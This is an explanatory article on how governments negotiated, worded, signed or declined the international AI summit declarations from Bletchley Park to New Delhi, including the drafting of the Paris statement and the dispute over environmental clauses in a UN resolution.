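# Disputes over the wording of international AI declarations

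## What international AI declarations are and who has signed them

In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI) from a summit in Paris, as Reuters reported, although China, India and every member state of the European Union did. The refusals are puzzling because the statement created no legal duties.

Governments have issued a number of international declarations on AI since 2023, most prominently at a series of summits. A declaration is a joint political statement by governments that creates no legal duties. Some are titled "statement" or "communiqué" instead, but the difference in title doesn't matter. A government endorses or signs a declaration by agreeing to be listed beneath the text, and no parliament ratifies it afterwards. Canada's Department of Justice holds that states do not, strictly speaking, sign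 declarations, because conferences and international bodies approve them, but officials and journalists still use the word "sign".

### Declarations, treaties and UN resolutions

The Samoa Ombudsman's *Human Rights definition of key terms* (2022) lists four conditions for a treaty, drawn from the Vienna Conventions on the law of treaties. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. A summit declaration on AI is in writing and comes from states, but it fails the first condition because those states do not intend to create legal duties.

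Calling a text a declaration does not settle whether it is legally binding. The United Nations' *Definition of key terms used in the UN Treaty Collection* includes declarations among the instruments that bind at international law, along with conventions and protocols, so a reader has to judge from the wording whether the parties intended to be bound. None of the AI summit texts contains the word "shall", the verb treaties usually use to state duties, and none has a provision on ratification or entry into force. Lawyers are still working out exactly where the boundary between binding and non-binding texts lies. A United Nations report for the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, contains draft conclusions on the subject, and the first terms it defines are "non-legally binding" and "agreement".

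A declaration lacks the force of a legal norm but is still "a commitment of will" by whoever issues it, according to the UN thesaurus under the heading *Declarations*.

A resolution of the UN General Assembly is also usually only a recommendation to states. Unlike a declaration, it has no list of signatories. The Assembly adopts it as an organisation of 193 members, either by a vote or by consensus, which means that no participant formally objects. A state that stays silent during a consensus adoption lets the text pass, whereas a state that does nothing at a summit is visibly missing from the list.

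A host that cannot get agreement, or wants to go further than its guests, can publish a chair's summary, which represents only the host's views. The United Kingdom published one in 2023 alongside the declaration its guests had agreed to. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes itself as a statement by the country in its capacity as chair.

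### What a signature does

A signatory that later acts against a declaration breaks no law, but other governments, journalists and campaigners can quote its own words back at it. Governments prepare their signatures with this in mind. *End of Written Procedure* (Council of the European Union, 2025) records how the EU came to endorse the Paris statement. The Council, in which the member states sit, opened a written vote on 5 February 2025, extended it twice and closed it on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit began. All delegations voted in favour, but Italy thought its signature mattered enough to put a reservation into the minutes, saying it would decide later whether to join a public-interest AI platform that the statement mentioned, because too few details were available.

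Later declarations also refer to earlier ones. The leaders who met in Seoul in 2024 wrote that they were building on the work done at Bletchley Park the year before, and the Paris signatories commended both meetings. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), presented the Paris text as a continuation of the two earlier ones. A government that accepts a phrase in one declaration can therefore expect to see it again in a later one, where objecting is harder because it has already agreed to it. However, the New Delhi declaration of 2026 names none of the earlier summits.

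Declarations are also aimed at domestic audiences and industry. Companies made voluntary promises alongside the governments' texts in Seoul and again in New Delhi. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two from New Delhi, which were to publish anonymised data on how people use AI systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages. For voters, the Indian government's magazine ran a cover story headlined *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (New India Samachar, 2026). Refusing to sign can also be aimed at voters. In February 2025, the British prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that the country would only sign what was in its national interest. These examples show governments using signatures as signals, but they do not show whether companies or voters change their behaviour in response.

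### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first summit, called the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The hosts capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI capabilities, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration.

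South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, with the United Kingdom as co-chair. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration with an annex on the science of AI safety. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a separate statement. China signed neither the declaration nor the ministerial statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, collects all of these texts.

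France, with India as co-chair, held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. CSIS reads the change of name as a shift from safety towards AI adoption. The summit was also far larger than earlier ones, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and CSIS judges that this made consensus much harder to reach. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 ended with even more signatories to its declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

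Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The Swiss government says it aims to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Its announcement does not mention a declaration, so it is unclear whether there will be one. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

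The numbers in the table come from the lists that governments published with the texts. The Bletchley Park list is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Paris list is in the version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, and the New Delhi list is in the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Date | Host | Title | Signatories | Notable absentees |
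|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Russia |
| 21 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | China, India |
| 22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil |
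| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| 19 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, usually "New Delhi Declaration" | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |

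Eight countries appear in every row: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. So does the EU.

The absences in the last column are not necessarily refusals. A country may not have been invited, may have sent nobody, or may not have received clearance from its capital in time. Six countries that signed at Bletchley Park are missing from the Paris list: the United States and the United Kingdom, whose absence made headlines, and Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, whose absence did not. All of them except Türkiye signed in New Delhi. Seven countries that signed in Paris are missing from the New Delhi list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. The lists alone do not explain any of these absences.

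### Why the counts differ

News reports and even official sources disagree about how many countries signed in Paris and New Delhi, because some count organisations as countries and some quote a list that later changed.

The first list of signatories to the Paris declaration, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), was published on 11 February and had 73 entries. Estonia appeared twice, and fifteen entries were organisations rather than countries, including the UN, the OECD, the French university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. The French presidency then corrected the list. The version in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) has 60 entries. It adds Cambodia, removes the duplicate Estonia, and keeps only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission.

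So 58 is the number of countries, as The Brussels Times used it in *Paris Summit* (2025), and 60 is the number of signatories. The figure of 61 is harder to explain. AL24 News, in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), attributed it to the Élysée and applied it to countries, while CSIS applied it to "countries and regional blocs". Neither published list yields 61. A version that had already added Cambodia but still listed Estonia twice would, though that is a guess. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a count of 64, which matches the first list if one removes the duplicate and counts only the 57 countries and the seven intergovernmental bodies.

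The New Delhi numbers are easier to reconcile because the list grew. On 21 February 2026, India's state broadcaster put the total at 88 countries and international organisations (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke that down into 86 countries and two organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Three days later, his ministry announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

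One official list, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 entries, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Another, from the foreign ministry, has 92 entries, and Colombia is the only one that the earlier announcements do not account for. Both lists end with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor countries, so the longer list includes 90 countries.

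Press accounts blurred the distinction between countries and international organisations. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote of "some 91 countries", which counts the EU and the agricultural fund as countries. *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) counted 89 countries and the EU but left out the fund. The loose usage is partly excusable because a note under the Bletchley Declaration says that "countries" there includes international organisations, so anyone who refers to 29 countries at Bletchley Park is following the document's own usage. The EU's signature also adds less than it seems to, at least in Paris and New Delhi, where all 27 member states also signed individually.

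### Terms for the subject matter and for drafting

Three terms recur in the disputes. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At Bletchley Park, governments tied the term to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones of the day, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one now. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Bletchley signatories used the milder phrase "issues of control". Global governance of AI means rules, standards or institutions for AI that states agree on, especially through the United Nations.

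Bracketed text is wording that drafters put in square brackets until the parties agree on it. The Council of the European Union circulated a draft of the New Delhi text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the date on the final version. The draft had no square brackets left, but it still had blanks for the number of countries and placeholders (A, B, C) for their names, so the wording was in place before the signatories were listed.

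Under a silence procedure, a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. The EU instead held a written vote on the Paris statement, in which each delegation had to vote. A state that lets a text pass can still dissociate itself from a passage by formally stating that it does not accept it. Italy's note in the Council minutes was weaker than a dissociation, because Italy rejected no passage and only kept its options open on one project.

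Agreed language is wording that drafters copy from an earlier accepted text to avoid reopening an argument. For example, the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in the title of a resolution on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024, in the Seoul Declaration two months later, and in the Paris statement the year after.

The operative verb determines how far signatories bind themselves politically. Governments that "take note of" an initiative do little more than acknowledge that it exists, while "commit to" is much stronger. In the Bletchley Park declaration, governments "resolve to" cooperate on frontier AI risks, which is nearly as strong as "commit to". The New Delhi declaration mostly uses "recognize" and "take note of".

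## How a declaration is drafted and where disagreement enters

Most of the argument over a summit declaration is finished before leaders arrive. The host government writes a first draft, sends it to other capitals, collects their amendments and puts brackets round any wording still in dispute. After the 2025 Paris summit, the Paris-based news site Worldcrunch wrote that diplomats and experts usually work on the text for weeks and leave only a few bracketed passages for heads of government to settle. The AI summits have no standing secretariat or rules of procedure, so each host can shorten or skip these steps.

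### The host's draft and the capitals' comments

The host's first draft sets the headings, the order and much of the vocabulary. This gives the host an advantage, because other governments must ask for changes that it can simply refuse. An analyst writing for eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on e-commerce, saw "French handwriting" in the phrase "energy-friendly AI" in the Paris text, citing France's strong nuclear industry and its rather smooth passage through recent energy transitions.

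Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of a working group on AI governance, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months to prepare for the Paris summit. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. By mid-December 2024, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex had seen a draft closing statement. Hersey (2024) reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* that the organisers hoped for consensus on a system of AI governance and expected a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (an intergovernmental group) and the network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

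EU papers show how governments receive and comment on a draft. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the dates. In November 2024 the European Commission told member states that it intended to endorse whatever statements came out of the summit, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate them. The Commission presented drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written feedback. On 31 January Austria sent comments on the Élysée draft, according to the Austrian parliament's register of EU documents. The Commission submitted the final version on 4 February.

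The next day, the Council of the European Union asked member states whether they authorised the endorsement, and its *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told them to answer "YES or NO". A government could attach a unilateral statement to its answer, as Italy did, but the form had no place for amendments, so EU members had to raise any objection to the wording in January.

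A bracketed phrase remains unsettled until the delegations delete it, reword it or trade it for something else. When rewording fails, drafters use agreed language, which is wording that governments have already accepted in an earlier text. The Paris statement omitted the new forum in the December draft. Instead, the participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both of which UN members had accepted in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The wording is strong, but most signatories took on little new by accepting it because they had made the commitment five months earlier.

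Repeating a phrase also creates no legal duty. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025), written for the UN's International Law Commission, cites the tribunal in the South China Sea case between the Philippines and China. The tribunal rejected China's argument that a series of bilateral statements had reinforced one another until they became binding, holding that repeating aspirational political statements does not in itself produce a binding agreement. A government that resists a familiar phrase therefore does so mostly for political reasons, which can change with an election.

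### Silence, consensus and the open list

If the chair uses a silence procedure, the text becomes final unless a state objects by the deadline. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens the negotiation.

In June 2020, the UN General Assembly was preparing a declaration for the 75th anniversary of the UN Charter. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* describes two disputes over the draft. One was about the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which several governments associated with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The United Kingdom wrote to object on behalf of India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and the Assembly's president replaced the phrase with "the common future of present and coming generations", which means almost the same thing but lacks the association with Xi.

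The United States then broke silence over a paragraph on climate. A diplomat told the newspaper that the problem was a reference to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Washington had given notice in November 2019 that it would leave the treaty. Nearly every state had joined it, so a reference to it had been very safe agreed language until Washington changed its policy.

That single objection held up the text for all 193 members. A European diplomat expected the co-chairs, Sweden and Qatar, to find a way to separate out the United States on climate. The diplomat worried that a longer delay would tempt other states to reopen more passages, such as those on human rights. The General Assembly adopted the declaration that September.

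The same objection would not have delayed a declaration at an AI summit, because the host opens the text for signature and a government that dislikes it can decline to sign but cannot block it. By the count in MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025), some forty of the roughly 100 countries that took part in Paris did not sign.

Under consensus, a host has to write for the least willing government in the room, but that government has to take the blame if it blocks a text that everyone else wants. When each government can choose whether to sign, refusing is easier because it doesn't block the text, and an objector's only leverage is how much the host wants its signature. The host has to decide which signatures, and how many, it would give up for a stronger clause. Losing the United States matters much more than losing a small country, because most of the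 leading AI companies are based there and its government has the most direct authority over them. France kept its wording and lost two of the most important signatories. A year later, India wrote its New Delhi text to win broad support.

### Verbs, qualifiers and footnotes

A drafter who wants to keep a subject in the text while asking less of the signatories usually starts by weakening the operative verb. Drafters changed the Paris statement in this way before it became public. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared it with an early draft in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley Park and Seoul. In the final version they only "note" those commitments, which removes the grounds for asking a government for monitoring results. The final version also omits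 the work of the network of AI safety institutes, which the early draft had mentioned.

A drafter can also report an event instead of promising anything. The Paris paragraph on energy, which begins "We have discussed", mainly reports that a discussion took place.

Such precise differences between verbs are hard to preserve in translation. The Élysée published a French version, marked as a translation from English, and some of its wording differs in strength from the original. In English the signatories "commend" the role of the Bletchley Park summit, while in French they stress it ("soulignons"). They are "welcoming" an energy observatory in English and creating one ("créer") in French. Their "commitment" to start a UN dialogue becomes their will ("volonté") to do so. The observatory clause is stronger in French and the other two are weaker, so the translators do not seem to have consistently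 strengthened or weakened the text. But a French official and a Canadian official quoting their own governments' copies will be quoting slightly different promises.

Qualifiers limit where a verb applies without changing the verb itself. At Bletchley Park, governments noted the relevance of cooperation, "where appropriate", on common principles and codes of conduct, and each government decides what is appropriate. The Paris sentence on earlier commitments similarly includes the word "voluntary", which reminds readers that nobody had to make them. The Paris text also favours open AI models, but only "in compliance with countries frameworks". A state that restricts such models can sign without contradicting itself, since its restrictions are part of its framework.

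Footnotes have the advantage that they narrow a text without reopening sentences that others have already accepted. The final Paris statement, as the Élysée published it, has three:

- One limits the whole statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", which spares governments an argument about weapons.
- One names the nine "founding members" of the statement's public-interest AI platform: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Italy, which had kept its options open, is not among them, and with the list in place it could sign without appearing to have joined.
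- One ties the phrase "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began in 2003. Governments have long disagreed about how far companies and campaigners should share in decisions about technology, and the footnote sends the reader to an older compromise on that question instead of attempting a new one.

### Deliberate ambiguity and informal agreements

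Sometimes a drafter can satisfy two governments only with a word that each of them reads differently. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. The Paris signatories made it a priority to ensure that AI is "open", which in English can mean that developers release their models for others to use and modify, or that everybody has access to AI. The French translators had to choose one meaning and wrote "ouverte à tous" (open to all). People outside the negotiations can't tell whether the drafters left the English word vague on purpose, but the vagueness suited signatories with very different policies on releasing models.

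"Governance" is another word that can be read in several ways. The Paris working group took what Singh and Verdier call "a broad lens", from technical standards to targeted public policies. Governments that want binding rules and those that want only shared standards can both recognise the need for "cooperation on AI governance".

Ambiguity in a treaty tends to lead to a dispute, and a court may have to decide which reading is right. A declaration on AI has no court, so conflicting readings can coexist for years. Ambiguity therefore causes fewer problems in a declaration, but vague wording that attracts some signatories can still put off others. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that one reason the United Kingdom gave for not signing in Paris was that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

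Governments use informal texts because they want the same flexibility. When the International Law Commission took up the subject, states urged it not to prescribe how they should write such agreements. According to Forteau, Malaysia opposed even a list of model clauses because standardisation could limit states' flexibility. Many foreign ministries nevertheless follow their own drafting codes to keep a text from looking like a treaty. Portugal prefers "signatories" to "parties", and "will" and "decide" to "shall" and "agree". Iran avoids even the word "agreement". Colombia checks that the wording expresses good intentions or aspirations and that the text has no clause on ratification or entry into force.

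The Paris statement fits these codes in using "participants" and "we will", but it has no sentence declaring itself non-binding. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents draft conclusions under which an express clause of this kind is "normally sufficient" to establish what the participants intended. Without one, a lawyer has to weigh the wording and the circumstances as a whole. For a summit statement like this one, the answer is hardly in doubt, since the EU, for one, classed it as a "non-binding instrument" from the start.

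Legal advisers have some reason to read these declarations closely. Members of the Commission's drafting committee pointed out that even a non-binding agreement can count as later practice in interpreting a treaty. A loose phrase about international law in a declaration could therefore be used to argue about what an existing treaty means. The risk is small, and no government has publicly given it as a reason for refusing an AI declaration, but it helps explain why officials spend so much time on texts that create no duties.

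### Three versions of the Paris statement

Unusually, outsiders can follow the last two weeks of the Paris statement's drafting. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduces a full draft dated 30 January 2025. The Council of the EU circulated its copy of the Élysée text on 7 February, and the French presidency published the final version on 11 February. Transformer reported that expectations of substantial revision were low, and a line-by-line comparison shows that the final text differs only slightly from the leak.

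| Passage | 30 January (leak) | 7 February (EU Council) | 11 February (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Footnote limiting the text to civil uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Footnote naming the platform's founding members | No | No | Yes |
| Footnote on the World Summit on the Information Society | No | No | Yes |
| Sentence on other governance work | Signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums | Signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Same as 30 January |
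| List of signatories | No | No | Yes |
| Everything else | – | Same wording | Same wording |

Only one sentence of substance changed across the three versions of the roughly 800-word text, and the original wording was later restored. All three versions refer to knowledge gained "though the creation of network of Observatories", where the drafters meant "through", and the copy on the Canadian prime minister's website has the same error. If delegations had still been working through the text line by line in February, one of them would probably have caught it. None of the versions contains square brackets marking disputed wording, so the leaders had no marked disputes left to settle.

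Transformer published the draft as a web page, and footnotes can get lost in copying, so their absence there doesn't prove they were added later. The evidence for a late addition is better for the civil-use footnote. The Council's cover note of 7 February describes the new version as having "a minor update in the title", and this footnote is attached to the title's first word. It is unclear who asked for it.

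The EU's member states had already voted to approve the version of 4 February. If the cover note is complete, the published statement drops the mapping sentence from that version and adds the civil-use footnote. Nobody seems to have minded, which suggests that neither change mattered much to the member states.

It is harder to explain why the mapping sentence appeared and then disappeared. France may have kept two versions of the draft in circulation and sent the EU the one it later dropped. Or a government may have objected. Under that sentence, every signatory would have claimed to have "worked towards" a map of AI governance, but only 29 states sat in the working group that did so, and the rest would have taken credit for others' work. "Take notes of" avoids this problem because signatories can take note of work they had no part in. The map moved to the separate statement that Singh and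 Verdier issued in their own names, which needed no other government's agreement.

Larger changes came before 30 January. The new global forum in the December draft is missing from the leak, and the promise to monitor earlier commitments had already become "we note". The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) seems to preserve more of the older wording. It quotes the summit declaration at length, but the passage does not match the adopted text, so it probably comes from an earlier draft. In that passage, the governments acted "to close all digital divides", to protect "human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment", and to promote social justice. In the leak and the final text, they act to "bridge" digital divides, and that sentence no longer mentions the environment or social justice. Human rights appear elsewhere in the statement,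 in lists of qualities and topics. These changes fit an MLex report of 4 February based on draft EU documents. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) found that the organisers had again scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance.

The Paris text seems to have been open to negotiation from some point before mid-December until the end of January. The Trump administration took office on 20 January, ten days before the date on the leaked draft. It inherited a nearly finished text, and any American comments on the December version would have come from the Biden administration.

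The United States objected late, and its objections did not change the text. According to RUSI, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The leaked draft already did not mention existential risk, and the passages on the environment and the United Nations stayed in the final text word for word. On the second day, *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance*, from the newsletter International Intrigue, described the declaration as in trouble and President Macron's team as playing down its importance, but the French did not reopen the wording.

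The text may also have changed little because most governments were content with it, and 58 countries did sign. According to the Council's note, delegations' feedback led to revisions in the final version, yet the body of the text the EU approved differs from the leak only in the mapping sentence. Either the delegations wanted few further changes after their meeting on 31 January, or France declined the changes they requested. The drafts don't show which happened. The evidence is clearer for the United States. If the reports of its demands are accurate, France had received them before it published the statement and chose to keep its text.

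## Clauses on environmental costs

The United States reportedly wanted the Paris statement to omit the environmental impact of AI, among other subjects. France kept the passages on it, which do not set limits or targets or mention the climate. Governments have nevertheless argued over similar wording elsewhere, partly because of what AI consumes and partly because of what such wording might later be used to justify.

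### Electricity and water use

Data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to an estimate by the International Energy Agency. In 2025 the agency projected that their use would more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. It expected renewable sources and batteries to supply half of the additional electricity, but it also called data centres a "significant" driver of growth in gas and coal power until the end of the decade. AI accounts for only part of these figures, which also include data centres that store photographs or stream films.

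Data centres' electricity demand is spread unevenly, so a global share of 1.5% understates the load in some places. Data centres cluster where network connections are good and power is cheap, and a few large ones can strain a regional grid. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A clause that placed real duties on data centres would therefore mainly affect those two countries.

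Water use is harder to measure. Many operators evaporate water to cool their servers, and the power stations that supply them often need water too. The IEA has estimated the total at about 560 billion litres a year, but any such estimate depends on how much of the supply chain is included. The total is also a poor measure of harm, because taking a litre from a dry river basin does more harm than taking one from a wet basin.

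### From efficiency goals to renewable-power targets

The weakest environmental clause treats energy efficiency as a technical goal, and the strongest sets rules for what governments or companies may build or how they must power it. The table lists recent wording from weakest to strongest.

| What the clause does | Example | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sets efficiency as a goal | New Delhi, February 2026: "the importance of developing energy efficient AI systems" | Better engineering, which companies already want because it lowers their bills |
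| Recognises AI's demand for resources | New Delhi, February 2026: "growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" | An admission that AI has costs |
| Supports measurement or disclosure | Paris, February 2025: "an observatory on the energy impact of AI" | Somebody to count the costs |
| Sets a limit or target | UN Secretary-General, July 2026: all AI data centres on renewable energy by 2030 | A change in how operators power what they build |

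Countries can easily agree on efficiency because it does not require anyone to use less. The New Delhi declaration, as India's Ministry of External Affairs published it, then includes the hope that affordable AI systems "may expand access to AI". If efficiency makes AI cheaper and more people use it, total consumption can rise, which economists call a rebound effect. India wanted AI to spread to poorer countries, so greater use was part of its aim.

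The New Delhi declaration acknowledges AI's growing demands only in a subordinate clause. Governments "underscore" the importance of efficient systems, then recognise a set of voluntary guiding principles and take note of a playbook on AI infrastructure. The declaration does not assign any organisation to measure anything, and it does not contain the words "climate", "environment" or "sustainable".

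The Paris statement uses warmer language, listing "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet" as one of its six priorities. But it does not define "sustainable", and the preceding priority uses the word for economic growth. The phrase about people and the planet echoes the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a 2023 initiative on finance for developing countries. The statement cites this pact along with the principle that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies". It thus includes, near its start, an assurance that each country chooses its own path.

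The more demanding part of the Paris text is the observatory, which it links to the IEA. Nobody can set or check a target without figures, so a government that fears a future target has some reason to resist measurement too. But the signatories only welcomed the observatory. The statement that the Élysée published contains no request for governments to supply data or for companies to disclose their consumption.

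International AI declarations included environmental wording before the Paris summit. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments named clean energy, biodiversity and climate among the fields in which AI could do good, but did not mention what AI itself consumes. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers encouraged developers to consider their environmental footprint, and companies to use low-power chips and run environmentally friendly data centres. The United States, then under the Biden administration, and the United Kingdom both signed that text, which addressed companies rather than governments.

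No summit declaration contains a limit or a target. The call in the table's last row came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who opened the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. He had made a similar appeal to large technology companies in 2025. He could ask for so much because he didn't need any government's agreement. Governments have not followed him, and the declaration a smaller group issued in November 2026 has no environmental clause.

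### The sustainability coalition launched in Paris

France offered a separate agreement to governments that wanted to do more. On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, it launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. The coalition started with more than 100 partners, including 37 technology companies, eleven countries and five international organisations. Kenya was a founding member, according to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*. Membership is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

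The British government declined to sign the summit's main statement but said it had signed the agreement on sustainability, so it seems unlikely that environmental wording was what kept it from signing. The United States endorsed neither text.

More than fifty countries endorsed a statement that promised to make AI sustainable for the planet, but only eleven were in the coalition at its launch. The difference shows that countries accept a phrase more easily than they join a project, though some of those that did not join may have lacked the staff or time to consider a second text.

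### The UN Environment Assembly's resolution of December 2025

Kenya took the issue of AI's environmental impact to the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members set UNEP's agenda. Naliaka (2025), in *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly*, reported in October that the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, had presented a draft resolution on the subject. Capital FM's *Kenya leads global push for safe, sustainable AI with draft resolution* gave the draft's title as "Safe, Responsible, and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and Planet". The end of that title closely follows the title of the Paris statement, which Kenya had signed eight months earlier. Although countries had already agreed to this wording in Paris, it was gone by December, when the draft's title had been shortened to "Environmental sustainability of artificial intelligence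 systems".

Delegates negotiated the draft in Nairobi in December 2025. The *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, describes a dispute over text that encouraged water efficiency in AI infrastructure and other ways to reduce AI's water and energy impacts. Many delegates found the text too prescriptive and wanted more work to ensure that such measures would not become outdated. Others replied that AI is not new and that its effects on water and energy are well documented. A small group later met separately to work on a paragraph about standards, norms or policies for "end-to-end" sustainability, which would have covered AI systems from the mining of their materials to their disposal.

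The Bulletin does not name the countries on each side, but annotated drafts do for one closely related question. An earlier version included a request for UNEP to study the environmental benefits, risks and impacts of AI "systems across their lifecycle". Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the European Union supported those words, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to delete them.

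The Emirates' position is the most interesting of the three because they had signed the Paris statement, which welcomed an observatory, but ten months later did not accept a request for a study of AI's whole lifecycle. The drafts don't include their reasons. They may have objected because a lifecycle study would cover mining, construction, water and fuel, and so reach much further into a country's economy than a database on electricity.

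The resolution nearly failed over finance. Saudi Arabia and Iran insisted that finance for AI in developing countries should come mainly from developed ones, while the United Kingdom and the EU argued that it should come from all sources. On 10 December the chair of the main negotiating committee said there was no consensus. Delegates kept talking informally and reached a provisional agreement the next day, according to UNEP's *Draft resolutions and decisions clustering* (2025). The Assembly adopted the text on 12 December.

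The adopted resolution no longer mentions the lifecycle of AI or its use of water and energy. It encourages governments to cooperate on sustainable AI by using AI to help the environment and by "minimizing its environmental impacts". It asks UNEP to produce an information report on the benefits, risks and impacts of AI and to help with a voluntary exchange of knowledge, both "subject to the availability of resources". It encourages partnerships and more investment but does not oblige rich countries to pay.

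On the scale above, the result is a weak form of measurement, though it is stronger than the New Delhi text because a named organisation has to produce a report. Kenya had wanted the text to specify what UNEP should count. Without the lifecycle wording, UNEP has to decide the study's scope itself, with whatever money it can find.

The EU co-sponsored the resolution, but the Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* says the final version "became less ambitious than what we had hoped for", although the EU did secure some references in the preamble. Preambles give the parties' reasons for acting but don't call for action, so negotiators often use them for wording that would not be accepted in the operative paragraphs. Kenya's environment minister, Deborah Barasa, was more positive and expected her country's resolutions to help in developing policies, strategies and monitoring tools, according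 to the Kenyan newspaper Nation. The AI resolution contains no provision for monitoring AI systems, so such tools would have to come from later decisions.

The United States played little part in weakening this text. Nation reported that its delegation told the Assembly it had "made the considered decision to step back from negotiations" on every resolution and decision. At the end, it dissociated itself from all of them and from the ministers' declaration. It complained of "climate change theater", language on gender and attempts to give UNEP new mandates, but raised no objection specific to AI.

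### The arguments over an environmental clause

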